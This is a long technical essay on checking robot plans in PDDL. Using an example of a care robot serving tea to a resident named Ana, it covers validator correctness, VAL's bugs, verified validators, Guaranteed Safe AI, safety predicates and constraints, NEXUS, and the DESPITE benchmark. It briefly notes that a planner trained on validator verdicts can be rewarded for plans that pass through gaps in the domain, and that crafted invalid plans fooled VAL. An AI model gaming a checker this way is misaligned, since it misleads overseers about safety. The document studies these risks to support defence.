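Checking the accepted plan takes 15 lookups (14 preconditions and one goal fact) and 10 additions or deletions. If the program stores the state in a hash table, each operation takes roughly constant time. The total time is therefore the time needed to read the files plus an amount proportional to the number of preconditions and effects across all steps.

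Finding a plan can be far harder than checking one. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for propositional STRIPS, the version whose operators contain no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with input size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in that class, and computer scientists generally assume that no polynomial-time method exists for it. The result holds even if every operator has only two positive preconditions and two effects.

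Bylander showed that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. To check whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from state *S*₁ to state *S*₂, a program tries every possible state *S*₃ as a midpoint and checks each half in the same way. Halving *N* brings it down to 1 after about log *N* rounds, so the program stores only about log *N* states at a time, although it may run for a very long time. To show that the problem is also as hard as anything in PSPACE, Bylander translated each possible move of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into an operator.

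Deletion is an essential part of what makes planning hard. If operators could only add facts, the state could only grow, and the shortest plan would have no more steps than there are facts. When operators can also delete facts, reaching one part of the goal may undo another, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Checking such a plan is also slow, because the validator has to process every step. Checking is therefore fast only relative to the plan's length, which is good enough for an assistive robot whose plans have a handful of steps.

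The tea problem is easy both to solve and to check. It has only 38 reachable states, so a plan that never returns to an earlier state has at most 37 steps, and a classical planner would find the four-step plan at once. The difference in difficulty between finding a plan and checking one matters more for training. Shi and colleagues' engine checks a plan in milliseconds, fast enough to score every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning. A plan that reached the whole goal without errors received one point more than a plan that reached it after an illegal action. After training, their 8-billion-parameter planner scored 97.3 out of 100 on the stricter measure, on household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1000 benchmark.

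A rejection proves less than an acceptance does, because it shows only that this plan is invalid, not that every plan is. Suppose the perception software omits `(ready ana)` from `:init`. No operator adds that fact, so no plan can work, but the validator will reject every attempt without reporting that the task is impossible. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is its own certificate, because anyone can check it by executing its steps. They add that a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

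Impossible tasks are easy to create by accident. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning tasks and used VAL to check the resulting plans. In one example, two stacked blocks must swap places, but no stack may be higher than one block, so there is no solution. Adding one sentence consistently halved performance across four reasoning models. People who need care have many such requirements, so if a robot takes them into account, some of its plans will probably be rejected.

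### What acceptance proves

Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the actions of a plan, *s*₀ the initial state and *G* the set of goal facts. Let *s*ᵢ be the state that the transition function gives after the first *i* actions.

*Theorem.* If the algorithm accepts the plan, then

- the plan is executable: pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ for every step *i*;
- the plan reaches the goal: *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ;
- no step violates a safety condition that the domain encodes as a precondition.

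*Proof.* The claim to prove by induction is that, once the loop has completed *i* steps without rejecting, the variable *s* in the algorithm equals *s*ᵢ and the first *i* actions were all executable. For *i* = 0 this is immediate, since line 3 sets *s* to *s*₀ and there are no actions yet. Now suppose the claim holds for *i* − 1 and the algorithm completes step *i*. It did not reject at line 8, so every fact in pre(*a*ᵢ) is in *s*, which equals *s*ᵢ₋₁, and *a*ᵢ is executable. Line 9 then replaces *s* with (*s*ᵢ₋₁ − del(*a*ᵢ)) ∪ add(*a*ᵢ), which is *s*ᵢ by definition. The claim therefore holds for every *i* up to *n*. The algorithm also passed line 10, so *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ. As for safety, a condition such as `(lidded ?d)` in `serve` is a precondition like any other, so executability already covers it. ∎

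Conversely, if the two files are well formed, a valid plan passes every test and the algorithm accepts it. Given such files, the algorithm therefore accepts exactly the plans that are valid relative to them. The proof holds regardless of where the plan came from.

A precondition restricts only the state in which an action begins, but a domain's author can sometimes prove that a condition holds in every state. For example, the author can prove by induction that Ana never has an open cup in any state of any accepted plan. She starts without a cup, only `serve` can give her one, `serve` requires the lid to be on, and no operator deletes `(lidded tea)`. If someone later added an operator for removing lids, the proof could break without causing any precondition to fail. The author therefore has to prove such results again after each change to the domain.

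### Five premises about the real room

The word `lidded` in that proof is only a label. An engineer needs five more premises to conclude that Ana will receive a closed cup of tea and come to no harm.

1. **The validator is correct.** It accepts a plan only if the plan is valid for the two files.
2. **The operators are true of the robot.** Whenever an action's preconditions hold in the room and the robot carries the action out, the listed effects follow and no other fact in the description changes. After `fit-lid`, for example, the lid really is on.
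3. **The initial facts are true.** Everything in `:init` holds in the room when the robot sets off and, under the closed-world assumption, everything missing from it is false.
4. **The robot does what each step names, and nothing else changes the facts.** It picks up Ana's tea and not her neighbour's, and Ana stays upright until it arrives.
5. **The safety predicates cover the harms that matter.** The tea domain has a predicate for the lid and none for the temperature of the tea.

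Given these premises, the same induction applies to the room. The recorded state matches the room at the start because the initial facts are true. Suppose it still matches before some step. The validator is correct, so the step's preconditions hold in the recorded state and therefore in the room. The robot does what the step names, the operator describes the result correctly and nothing else interferes, so the recorded state still matches the room after the step. At the end of the plan, Ana has her tea, and every encoded safety condition held when it was needed. If those conditions cover the harms that matter, she is also unhurt.

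A single false premise can lead the validator to accept an unsafe plan. Suppose the perception software mistakes a saucer on top of the cup for a lid and writes `(lidded tea)` into `:init` instead of `(unlidded tea)`. The validator now accepts the three-step plan it rejected above, and the robot hands Ana an open cup. The theorem is still true of the recorded state, in which the cup has a lid.

The first premise concerns only software, and researchers have largely settled it. Testing the last four requires examining a particular domain, its sensors, its robot and its list of hazards.

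### VAL and the verified validators

Howey and colleagues wrote VAL for the third planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. They meant it both to score plans and to clarify the planning language, because few people read a formal definition closely, whereas anyone can run a program on small examples and see how it treats them. A shared validator also checks every planner's output against the same reading of the language. This matters even for a planner with a soundness proof, because the proof holds only for its developers' own formulation.

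Confidence in planning competition results, and now in many results about language models, depends on one C++ program, VAL. Abdulaziz and Lammich found faults in both VAL and INVAL, a slower validator that Patrik Haslum wrote in Common Lisp to stay close to the written definition of PDDL.

The most serious fault was that VAL could treat two different facts as the same. Given objects named `O`, `OA`, `OB` and `AOB`, it treated the precondition `(P OA OB)` as satisfied when the state contained only `(P O AOB)`. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. The two facts are identical without their spaces, which suggests that VAL joined the names before comparing them. If so, the fault can arise only where one object's name begins with another object's name, and none of the six names in the tea problem does.

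The other bugs Abdulaziz and Lammich found did not cause false acceptances. VAL crashed on 111 of the competition instances and sometimes rejected valid plans that included an action with no preconditions. With its type checker on, INVAL ran forever on domains whose types form a cycle. After faults like these, the robot stays where it is if its execution program waits for an explicit acceptance and treats a crash or timeout as a refusal. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all the bugs to the developers. The false acceptance had not shown up on any competition benchmark, so years of ordinary use might not have revealed it.

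To address this, they proved a validator correct in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which a small core program checks every inference, so a bug elsewhere in the system can block a proof but can't produce a false theorem. They first defined a valid plan in logic. This definition doesn't have to run as a program, so it can be short. Defining how an action is applied takes 3 lines, compared with 23 in INVAL and 75 in VAL. They then wrote an efficient checking algorithm, proved that it agrees with the definition, and had Isabelle generate executable code from it. The final theorem is that the checker reports success if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid.

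Such a theorem is useful only if the definition it relies on is correct, so Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved several properties as sanity checks on that definition. One is that executing a well-typed plan never produces a badly typed state. They left out features whose meaning in PDDL is ambiguous. For example, PDDL's grammar lets an author declare a type whose parent is "either" of two others, but existing validators disagree about what that means. The tea files use only features that the verified validator supports.

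The verified validator is still reasonably fast. On a competition domain called visitall, its slowest run took about two and a half times as long as VAL's and roughly a fortieth as long as INVAL's. The definitions and proofs are publicly available in Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020), *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, so anyone with Isabelle can recheck them.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) does the same for plans whose actions take time. An engineer would need this after moving the tea domain to PDDL 2.1 with durations. The verified validator agreed with VAL on every test case, which is also mild evidence that VAL is correct on ordinary inputs. The verified validator was consistently slower than VAL but never needed more than a second for a plan.

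Neither verified validator has a correctness proof for its parser, which turns the text of the files into data. If the parser dropped a precondition from `serve`, the verified part would check plans against the wrong operator. A simple precaution is to run VAL as well and let the robot move only if both programs accept the plan, since two separately written programs are unlikely to share the same parsing error. With both checks in place, the correctness of the validator is by far the best supported of the five premises, so anyone worried about the robot has more reason to examine the other four first.

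### Guaranteed safe AI

A much more ambitious proposal also separates a description of the world, a statement of what is acceptable and a program that compares the two. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the serious failures. They want such systems to have a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

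The symbolic check has the same three components: a world model (the operators and the initial state), a specification (the goal and the protective preconditions), and a verifier (the validator). The proposal also allows checking an AI system's output without understanding the system, and the symbolic check treats a learned planner this way.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, and the tea example scores higher for its verifier than for its specification. The verifier is near the top because the table of states for the accepted plan is a proof that people can read and check for themselves, which the highest level requires. The specification fits level 3 of 7, which covers hand-written conditions for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. One of their own examples is a household robot for people who need support, and its specification includes "ensuring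 no harm comes to humans", which is much broader than the five preconditions of `serve`.

The world model is the weak component. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. In typed STRIPS each action has exactly one outcome. In the model the cup never slips, so no plan can fail a check because of a spill, and the domain cannot express that the robot drops one cup in a thousand.

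A rough calculation can account for an imperfect model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a plan of *n* steps that satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, the bound for the four-step tea plan is about 96%. Twenty such errands in a day take 80 steps, and the bound for completing all of them is about 45%. Nobody has measured ε for the tea domain, but the calculation shows how accurate the operators and facts must be before a valid plan is good evidence that a whole day of care will go as specified.

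In the talk *Using PDDL Planning to Ensure Safety in LLM-based Agents* (2026), Agustín Martinez Suñé presented work in which a language model translated instructions into PDDL so that a symbolic planner could enforce safety constraints. According to the project's page on the funding site Manifund, preliminary experiments suggested that this kept agents safe even under adversarial attack. The project later became part of a larger grant, and the planned benchmark is no longer its main focus.

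The best-known objection to the wider programme also applies to the tea robot. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that after proving a system safe relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. A published reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, counts this talk among the two most substantive critiques its author had seen.

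Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this point and gave two answers. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. Typed STRIPS has no way to do this. The second is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This applies to the tea robot, though its explicit assumptions may still be false.

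Hatfield-Dodds is right about what the proof leaves open, since four of the five premises are about whether the files match the room. But moving the problem there still helps, because an engineer and a nurse can examine `serve` once, at leisure, and the result applies to every later plan that uses it. Otherwise, someone would have to judge each new plan from a system whose workings nobody can inspect. The initial facts still need checking every time. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that neural networks are too large to verify doesn't apply here, because the validator never examines the network.

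Threat modelling is needed in either case. The domain has a precondition about lids only because someone first thought of scalds. Threat modelling matters more when a planner is trained on the validator's verdicts, because training rewards any plan that passes, including one that passes only because of a gap in the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that, for specifications in general, a proxy for harm that works in normal situations may stop working once a system optimises against it.

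## Expressing danger with predicates

A validator can reject a dangerous plan only if the domain encodes the danger. In typed STRIPS, authors encode it with safety predicates such as `lidded`, which are ordinary predicates included to let the validator recognise or block dangerous actions. A safety predicate can appear in a precondition, in a permission, in the goal or in a rule about the whole plan, and each placement misses different dangerous plans. Each variant of the tea domain in the code below starts from the original files.

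### A precondition and a way round it

Because `serve` requires `(lidded ?d)`, no accepted plan has the robot hand Ana an open cup. But `put-down` has no such condition. Suppose a carer asks the robot to leave the tea by the bed, and the learned planner writes the goal as `(item-at tea bedside)`. The validator then accepts this plan:

```
(pick-up robot1 tea kitchen)
(move robot1 kitchen bedside)
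(put-down robot1 tea bedside)
```

The plan leaves an open cup of hot tea within Ana's reach. The original goal does not prevent this either. In the six-step plan that fits the lid at the bedside, the open cup stands next to Ana until the lid is on.

Adding `(lidded ?i)` to `put-down` doesn't work. `lidded` takes a hot drink and `?i` can be any item, so the file would contain a type error. If `lidded` accepted every item, the robot could never put down the remote control, which has no lid. The condition the author wants is "the item has a lid or is not a hot drink", and typed STRIPS has no "or". Separate types and operators can express it instead:

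```
(:types robot person location item - object
        hot-drink plain-item - item)

(:action put-down
  :parameters (?r - robot ?i - plain-item ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (holding ?r ?i))
  :effect (and (item-at ?i ?l) (gripper-empty ?r)
               (not (holding ?r ?i))))

(:action put-down-hot
  :parameters (?r - robot ?d - hot-drink ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (holding ?r ?d) (lidded ?d))
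  :effect (and (item-at ?d ?l) (gripper-empty ?r)
               (not (holding ?r ?d))))
```

The problem file now has to declare the remote control as a `plain-item`. Narrowing `put-down` matters as much as adding `put-down-hot`, because if `put-down` still accepted any item, a plan could use it for the tea. With both changes, the validator rejects the three-step plan and the six-step plan.

This version is too strict if the lid falls off on the way. Once the robot updates its state, it has no valid plan for putting the cup down anywhere, even on the kitchen counter. A third operator, `put-down-open`, can allow the robot to put the open cup down where nobody could touch it. Its preconditions include `(unlidded ?d)` and `(out-of-reach ?l)`, and the problem file lists `(out-of-reach kitchen)`. The author then has to keep `out-of-reach` consistent with `beside`, as with any pair of opposite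 predicates.

To look for such loopholes systematically, the domain's designer writes the dangerous situation as a combination of facts and lists every operator that can add one of them. For open tea within Ana's reach, the facts are `(unlidded tea)`, `(item-at tea bedside)` and `(beside bedside ana)`. In the original domain, only `put-down` can add any of these, so it is the only operator that needs a guard, provided that the task doesn't start with open tea at the bedside. An operator for removing lids would add `unlidded` and need its own guard.

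The same method shows where one precondition can replace several. The robot can carry an open cup past Ana only if it is holding one, and only `pick-up` adds `holding`. The author can therefore split `pick-up` by type and require a lid in the version for hot drinks. Then, if the robot starts with an empty gripper and no operator removes lids, no accepted plan will have it drive with, put down or serve a hot drink in an open cup.

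### Permission to touch something

Some actions are physically harmless but still wrong. *How to Raise a Robot* (Hemken, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a care-home robot that has to clear a resident's table. The table holds the home's dishes, a newspaper the resident paid for and the resident's diary. The robot may take the dishes but must leave the diary. The paper gives the clearing operator the precondition `(non_personal ?obj)` and lists that fact for the dishes and the newspaper.

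The same encoding works in Ana's room, if her diary is at the bedside:

```
; pick-up gets one more precondition
:precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (item-at ?i ?l)
                   (gripper-empty ?r) (non-personal ?i))

; the problem file gets these facts in :init
(item-at diary bedside)
(non-personal tea)
(non-personal remote)
```

The validator now rejects any plan in which the robot picks up the diary. Marking the diary as `(personal diary)` and requiring `(not (personal ?i))` would have the same drawback as negation had for the lid, because the robot could take a new letter that nobody has classified. With `non-personal`, the robot cannot take the letter until someone lists it as `non-personal`.

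A permission of this kind applies to an object whatever the purpose, so the robot cannot pick up Ana's diary even if she asks for it. Adding arguments, as in `(may-carry ?i ?from ?to)`, helps, but then someone has to list many more facts. The precondition also restricts only `pick-up`, so a robot that never touches the diary could still record an open page with its camera.

Whether an object counts as personal depends on who writes the facts. Hemken and colleagues marked the newspaper as non-personal because it contains no private information. When they gave the task to ChatGPT 4 in plain English and told it not to touch anything it considered personal, it always left the newspaper on the table. The older ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes moved it. A validator would apply either judgement consistently, but it cannot determine which one the resident would share.

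Hemken and colleagues suggest that a symbolic planner could ask a language model how private an object is. This would save a lot of manual work, but the check would treat the model's mistakes as facts. They also mention existing systems in which a neural network makes access decisions with a precision of about 0.9. If that figure refers to the permissions granted, about one in ten of those permissions was wrong. They recommend symbolic constraints for critical rules and learned constraints where errors matter less.

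Their project started from Activity-Centric Access Control, a framework that attaches several kinds of condition to an activity. They translated conditions that must hold before the activity into PDDL preconditions, and its results into effects. Two other kinds had no direct translation. One of them, contextual conditions, depends on outside data, such as a care record stating that Ana may not drink before an operation. A program could look this up beforehand and write the answer into `:init`, but the validator would not detect any later change to the record.

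The other kind of condition must hold throughout the activity. Ana should stay upright the whole time the robot is handing her the cup, but `(ready ana)` in the preconditions of `serve` covers only the moment before the action starts. Hemken and colleagues concluded that such conditions require extensions to PDDL for actions that take time and can be interrupted. They also doubted that the method would scale to a real care home, because someone would have to consider every action, object and policy by hand.

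### A fact that harm deletes

An author can also let the domain describe harmful actions and make the goal rule them out. The problem file starts with the fact that Ana is unharmed, and its goal requires that she still is:

```
; in the domain file, under :predicates
(unharmed ?p - person)

; in the problem file
(:init ... (unharmed ana))
(:goal (and (has ana tea) (unharmed ana)))
```

Any operator that hurts a person deletes the fact that the person is unharmed, and no operator adds it. If any step in a plan hurts someone, that fact is therefore still missing from the final state, and the goal test detects this.

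Serving tea causes harm only if the cup is open. Ghallab and colleagues provide `when` for such cases: the effect after it occurs only if its condition held before the action. With `(lidded ?d)` removed from the preconditions of `serve`, its effects would include this line:

```
(when (unlidded ?d) (not (unharmed ?p)))
```

Typed STRIPS has no `when`, so one action becomes two operators:

```
(:action serve-lidded
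  :parameters (?r - robot ?d - hot-drink ?p - person ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (beside ?l ?p) (holding ?r ?d)
                     (ready ?p) (lidded ?d))
  :effect (and (has ?p ?d) (gripper-empty ?r)
               (not (holding ?r ?d))))

(:action serve-open
  :parameters (?r - robot ?d - hot-drink ?p - person ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (beside ?l ?p) (holding ?r ?d)
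                     (ready ?p) (unlidded ?d))
  :effect (and (has ?p ?d) (gripper-empty ?r)
               (not (holding ?r ?d)) (not (unharmed ?p))))
```

A plan that skips the lid now runs to the end. Its last step is `serve-open`, and the final state contains `(has ana tea)` but not `(unharmed ana)`, so the validator rejects the plan. The learned planner cannot avoid rejection by writing `serve-lidded` instead, because that operator requires a lid.

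The two-operator version is also safer when the state contains no fact about the lid, because neither operator then applies. With `when`, no harm would occur in the model and the validator would accept the plan.

Recording harm distinguishes a plan that the robot cannot carry out from one that it can carry out but that hurts someone. This is useful for testing learned planners, and the benchmark DESPITE uses a danger counter for a similar purpose. But the feedback is less direct than with a precondition, because a report that `(unharmed ana)` is missing at the end doesn't identify the harmful step. The validator should therefore also log which step deleted the fact.

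Unlike a precondition, this encoding protects Ana only if the goal mentions her, and the learned planner may write the goal. A separate program should therefore add an `unharmed` fact to `:init` and to the goal for every person in the problem file. This still doesn't protect a visitor whom the file doesn't list.

The `put-down` loophole also remains open until the author writes a harmful version of that operator. Open tea on the bedside table is a risk, but it may never scald anyone. Deleting `(unharmed ana)` in the operator would represent a possible injury as certain, while keeping it would leave the risk out of the domain.

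### Rules over the whole plan

All these encodings spread a danger over individual operators. It would be simpler to say once that no open hot drink may stand within anyone's reach. PDDL 1.2 has a construct that seems made for this:

```
(:safety
  (forall (?d - hot-drink ?l - location ?p - person)
    (or (lidded ?d) (not (item-at ?d ?l)) (not (beside ?l ?p)))))
```

The domain file must list `:safety-constraints`, along with the flags for `forall` and `or`. Ghallab and colleagues first describe these constraints as "background goals that must be satisfied throughout the planning process", but the rule they then give is weaker, requiring only that no constraint is false when the plan ends. A plan may therefore break a constraint partway through, as long as the constraint is true again by the end.

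In the tea example, the construct catches the three-step plan, which ends with open tea next to Ana. It misses the six-step plan, in which the open cup stands next to her for one step before getting its lid. A scald takes only a moment, so the six-step plan is unsafe even though it passes.

For details, the manual refers readers to *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni wanted planners to avoid harm without a full numerical model of how good or bad each outcome is. They defined two kinds of constraint. Let *C* be a condition on particular objects, *s*₀ the initial state and *s*ₙ the final one.

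- `dont-disturb(C)`: if *C* holds in *s*₀, it must hold in every state of the plan.
- `restore(C)`: if *C* holds in *s*₀, it must hold in *s*ₙ, unless the goal itself contradicts it.

A planner must refuse an order that it can fulfil only by breaking a `dont-disturb` constraint. It may break a `restore` constraint, which covers tidiness such as closing drawers, if an order requires it. The PDDL manual illustrates its `:safety` constraints with a rule against deleting files that have no backup on tape, which Weld and Etzioni used as an example of `dont-disturb`. But `:safety` constraints are tested only at the end of a plan, as `restore` constraints are, so an author who relies on the name `:safety` gets a rule suited to tidiness.

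Both constraints apply only to new violations. If a visitor has already left open tea beside Ana, the robot need not do anything about it. Under the formal definition of `dont-disturb`, it could even carry that cup away and bring it back still open, because the condition was false at the start. Weld and Etzioni accepted this because a set of constraints that only forbid changes for the worse is always consistent. For ordinary constraints on behaviour, no program can decide in every case whether a set is consistent.

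Even the weak rule in PDDL 1.2 has little practical use. The manual does not mention safety constraints when it defines what its solution checker tests. The reference site planning.wiki rates planner support for `:ucpop`, a bundle of features that includes safety constraints, as poor or non-existent.

PDDL 3 comes much closer to what the tea robot needs. Its constraints apply to the whole sequence of states:

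```
(:constraints
  (forall (?d - hot-drink ?l - location ?p - person)
    (always (or (lidded ?d) (not (item-at ?d ?l)) (not (beside ?l ?p))))))
```

`always` requires the condition to hold in every state, so this rule excludes both the three-step and the six-step plan. Other keywords require something to happen at some point (`sometime`), no more than once (`at-most-once`) or before something else (`sometime-before`). planning.wiki rates planner support for these constraints as medium and their use as low.

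PDDL 3 constraints also cannot directly express rules about actions, as Huang and colleagues point out in their work on adding one-sentence constraints to standard planning tasks. One of their examples is the rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* introduces constraints on actions to fill this gap. Language models also have difficulty writing the rules. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models did worse in PDDL 3 than in plain PDDL, mainly because they made more syntax errors.

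### Temporal logic in NEXUS

Temporal logic allows more complicated rules of the same kind. It adds operators for sequences of states to ordinary logic. **G** means "in every state from now on", **F** "now or in some later state", **X** "in the next state" and **U** "until". The tea rule becomes

**G** ¬(unlidded(tea) ∧ item-at(tea, bedside))

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula can leave out `beside` because the bedside is always within Ana's reach.

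*NEXUS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household planner that keeps its safety rules in this form and learns new ones. When a user asks it to pour coffee onto a laptop, a language model flags the danger and describes it in several ways. The model then translates each description into several formulas, and a vote among them selects the rule. In this example, the vote selected **G** ¬pouredLiquid(laptop, liquid). One losing candidate was **G** ¬pour(bowl, laptop, coffee), which would have allowed pouring the same coffee from a cup.

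During planning, the program updates each formula after every step, keeping only what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy. If a formula becomes false, no later steps can repair the violation, so the program abandons that branch of its search. Most rules in NEXUS forbid some fact from ever becoming true. For these, the program only has to check whether the forbidden fact is in the state. If it is, the plan has broken the rule; otherwise, the rule carries over unchanged. A validator for the tea domain could do the same with one extra line after it computes each new state.

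NEXUS also distinguishes unsafe tasks from impossible ones. If it finds no plan, it searches again without the safety rules. If the second search succeeds, the system refuses the task as unsafe. A validator that only rejects plans does not make this distinction.

Cui and colleagues tested the system on 299 safe and 299 unsafe household tasks in a simulator. After 40 practice tasks, it had written 47 rules, 34 of them distinct. It then completed 75% of the safe tasks and under 2% of the unsafe ones. The system took its facts directly from the simulator, so perception errors did not affect these results.

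One of Cui and colleagues' comparisons is directly relevant to the `put-down` loophole. When their system improved only its operators and learned no safety rules, its success rate on safe tasks rose from 55% to 70%, but its refusal rate on unsafe tasks fell from 79% to 65%. They explain that a richer set of operators creates more routes to unsafe states. Extending a hand-written domain is likely to cause the same problem.

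### Turning whole-plan rules into operators

A validator for typed STRIPS cannot read `:constraints` or temporal logic, but a program can often translate such rules into operators the validator can read. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) does this for constraints that involve no numbers or clock times. The method relies on regression, working out what must be true before an action for a condition to hold after it.

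Applied to the `always` rule for Ana's tea, regression gives the following results:

- `(put-down robot1 tea bedside)` puts the cup within Ana's reach. The rule holds afterwards only if `(lidded tea)` holds before, so this becomes a new precondition.
- `(put-down robot1 tea kitchen)` needs no change, because nobody is beside the kitchen counter.
- `pick-up` deletes the tea's location and `fit-lid` adds the lid, so the rule holds after either of them.
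- `move` and `serve` change neither the lid nor the tea's recorded location. If the rule held before, it still holds.

Only one instantiated action changes. The translation finds the loophole automatically and still allows the robot to put an open cup down in the kitchen. The program also has to test the initial state, because no precondition can prevent a violation that exists before the first step.

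Other rules depend on what has already happened, so the state must record it. Suppose a carer must check the tea before Ana gets it. An operator for the check adds `(checked tea)`, and `serve` requires that fact. For such rules in general, Bonassi and colleagues turn the original problem into one with conditional effects that has a solution exactly when the original does. Splitting operators, as with `serve-open`, then removes the conditional effects.

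| Rule | Translation into typed STRIPS |
|---|---|
| `:safety` in PDDL 1.2, `restore` | extra conditions in the goal, with additional operators if they contain "or" |
| `dont-disturb` | preconditions, for objects whose condition holds at the start |
| `always` in PDDL 3, "never" rules in temporal logic | preconditions and a test of the initial state |
| `sometime`, `at-most-once` and rules about order | facts that record what has happened, and split operators |
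| nested temporal-logic formulas | facts that record what the formula still requires, and often many split operators |
| deadlines and numeric limits | only with a few fixed levels |

An engineer with a verified validator for the smaller language has good reason to translate the rules into that language. The translation program then needs checking too, because an error could remove a safety rule without causing any plan to fail.

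### Amounts, temperatures, durations and probabilities

Many dangers are a matter of degree, but a predicate can only be true or false. PDDL 1.2 offered numbers, and the `pour` operator in its manual adds the contents of two containers and requires that the total fit into the second. The International Planning Competition lists numeric variables among the unused features that the 2000 subset left out. In typed STRIPS, an author can write `(room-for ?from ?to)` and leave the arithmetic to the program that fills in the initial state, but that fact may no longer be true after the first pour.

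Dangers that depend on a running total are harder still to express. If Ana's doctor limits how much she drinks in a day, the total can be dangerous even though each cup of tea is harmless by itself. An author can count cups with a chain of objects, but the chain doesn't represent half-finished cups. Weld and Etzioni considered the stricter requirement that an agent use as little of a resource as possible, and noted that it may require examining every plan that reaches the goal. A validator that receives a single plan can check whether that plan stays within a limit, but not whether another plan would have used less.

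For temperature, the usual substitute is a predicate such as `(cool-enough ?d)`. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and once the perception software has applied it, the validator treats tea one degree above the limit exactly like tea that has just boiled. Tea also cools on its own, but in typed STRIPS only actions change the state. A `wait` operator could move the tea from `scalding` to `warm`, but its author would have to decide how long the robot waits, which depends on the cup, the room and how full the cup is.

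Durations are a problem because typed STRIPS describes only the states between actions. Splitting `serve` into a start and an end would let the validator test `(ready ana)` at those two points, but not in between. The rules in NEXUS have a similar limit. Cui and colleagues state that their domain is too coarse to represent a cup slipping in the gripper or the motion of a liquid during pouring, and they leave these details to the low-level controller.

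Probabilities are the hardest to handle, because forbidding every action with any chance of harm would forbid almost all care. A domain author can forbid steps whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, say 1%, by leaving out the permission fact those steps require. A validator would then reject a one-step plan with a 1.1% risk but accept a ten-step plan with a 0.9% risk at each step, even though the ten-step plan has about an 8.6% chance of causing harm if the risks are independent.

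## Invalid plans and dangerous plans: what learned planners get wrong

Someone tells a robot holding a knife, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." In one plan, the robot goes to the table and puts the knife on it. In another, it goes to the table, opens a drawer, puts the knife inside and closes the drawer. The robot can carry out either plan, and both achieve the goal of putting the knife down, but the first leaves the knife where the child can take it.

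*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two knife plans to distinguish invalid plans from dangerous ones, which work but cause harm on the way. A validator whose domain covers only knives, tables and drawers would accept both plans.

The same plan can be invalid in one domain and valid but dangerous in another. Serving Ana's tea without a lid is invalid in the original tea domain, but it would be valid and dangerous if `serve` did not require a lid.

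### How DESPITE counts danger

Zhang and colleagues built DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks that measures invalid plans and dangerous plans separately. Each task has two versions in PDDL, and the language model is given only the basic one, which contains the objects, actions, initial state and goal. This version includes clues to the danger, such as `child_near(table)`, but no statement that anything is dangerous.

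The hidden version adds a danger counter that starts at zero. Some actions raise it through a conditional effect. For example, putting the knife on the table raises the counter only if a child is near the table. The validator runs the model's plan against both versions, and the plan counts as safe if it is valid and the counter is still zero at the end.

Because a single increase makes a plan unsafe, the counter is equivalent to the fact `(unharmed ana)`, which harmful actions delete and no action restores. The benchmark would need a number only if it tolerated a few minor dangers or if cleaning up a spill could lower the count. The paper's formal definition allows both.

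Three rates summarise a model's results:

- Feasibility is the share of tasks with a valid plan.
- Safety is the share with a valid plan that triggers no danger.
- Safety intention is the share of plans that avoid the danger, whether or not they would work.

To measure safety intention, the program changes the state before each step so that the step's preconditions hold, and it skips any action that the domain doesn't define. Suppose a model's plan is to fit the lid on Ana's tea, drive to the bedside and serve the tea. The plan is invalid because it has no step for picking up the cup. The program therefore puts the cup in the gripper before `serve`, and because the lid is on, the plan counts as avoiding the danger.

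### Better planners, dangerous plans

Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 hard tasks, which they selected because a panel of seven models did badly on them. They ran the proprietary models in November 2025. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The share of dangerous plans is calculated as feasibility minus safety.

| Model | Invalid | Dangerous | Safe | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
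| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.5 | 18.5 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4 | 28.3 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.7 | 43.0 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
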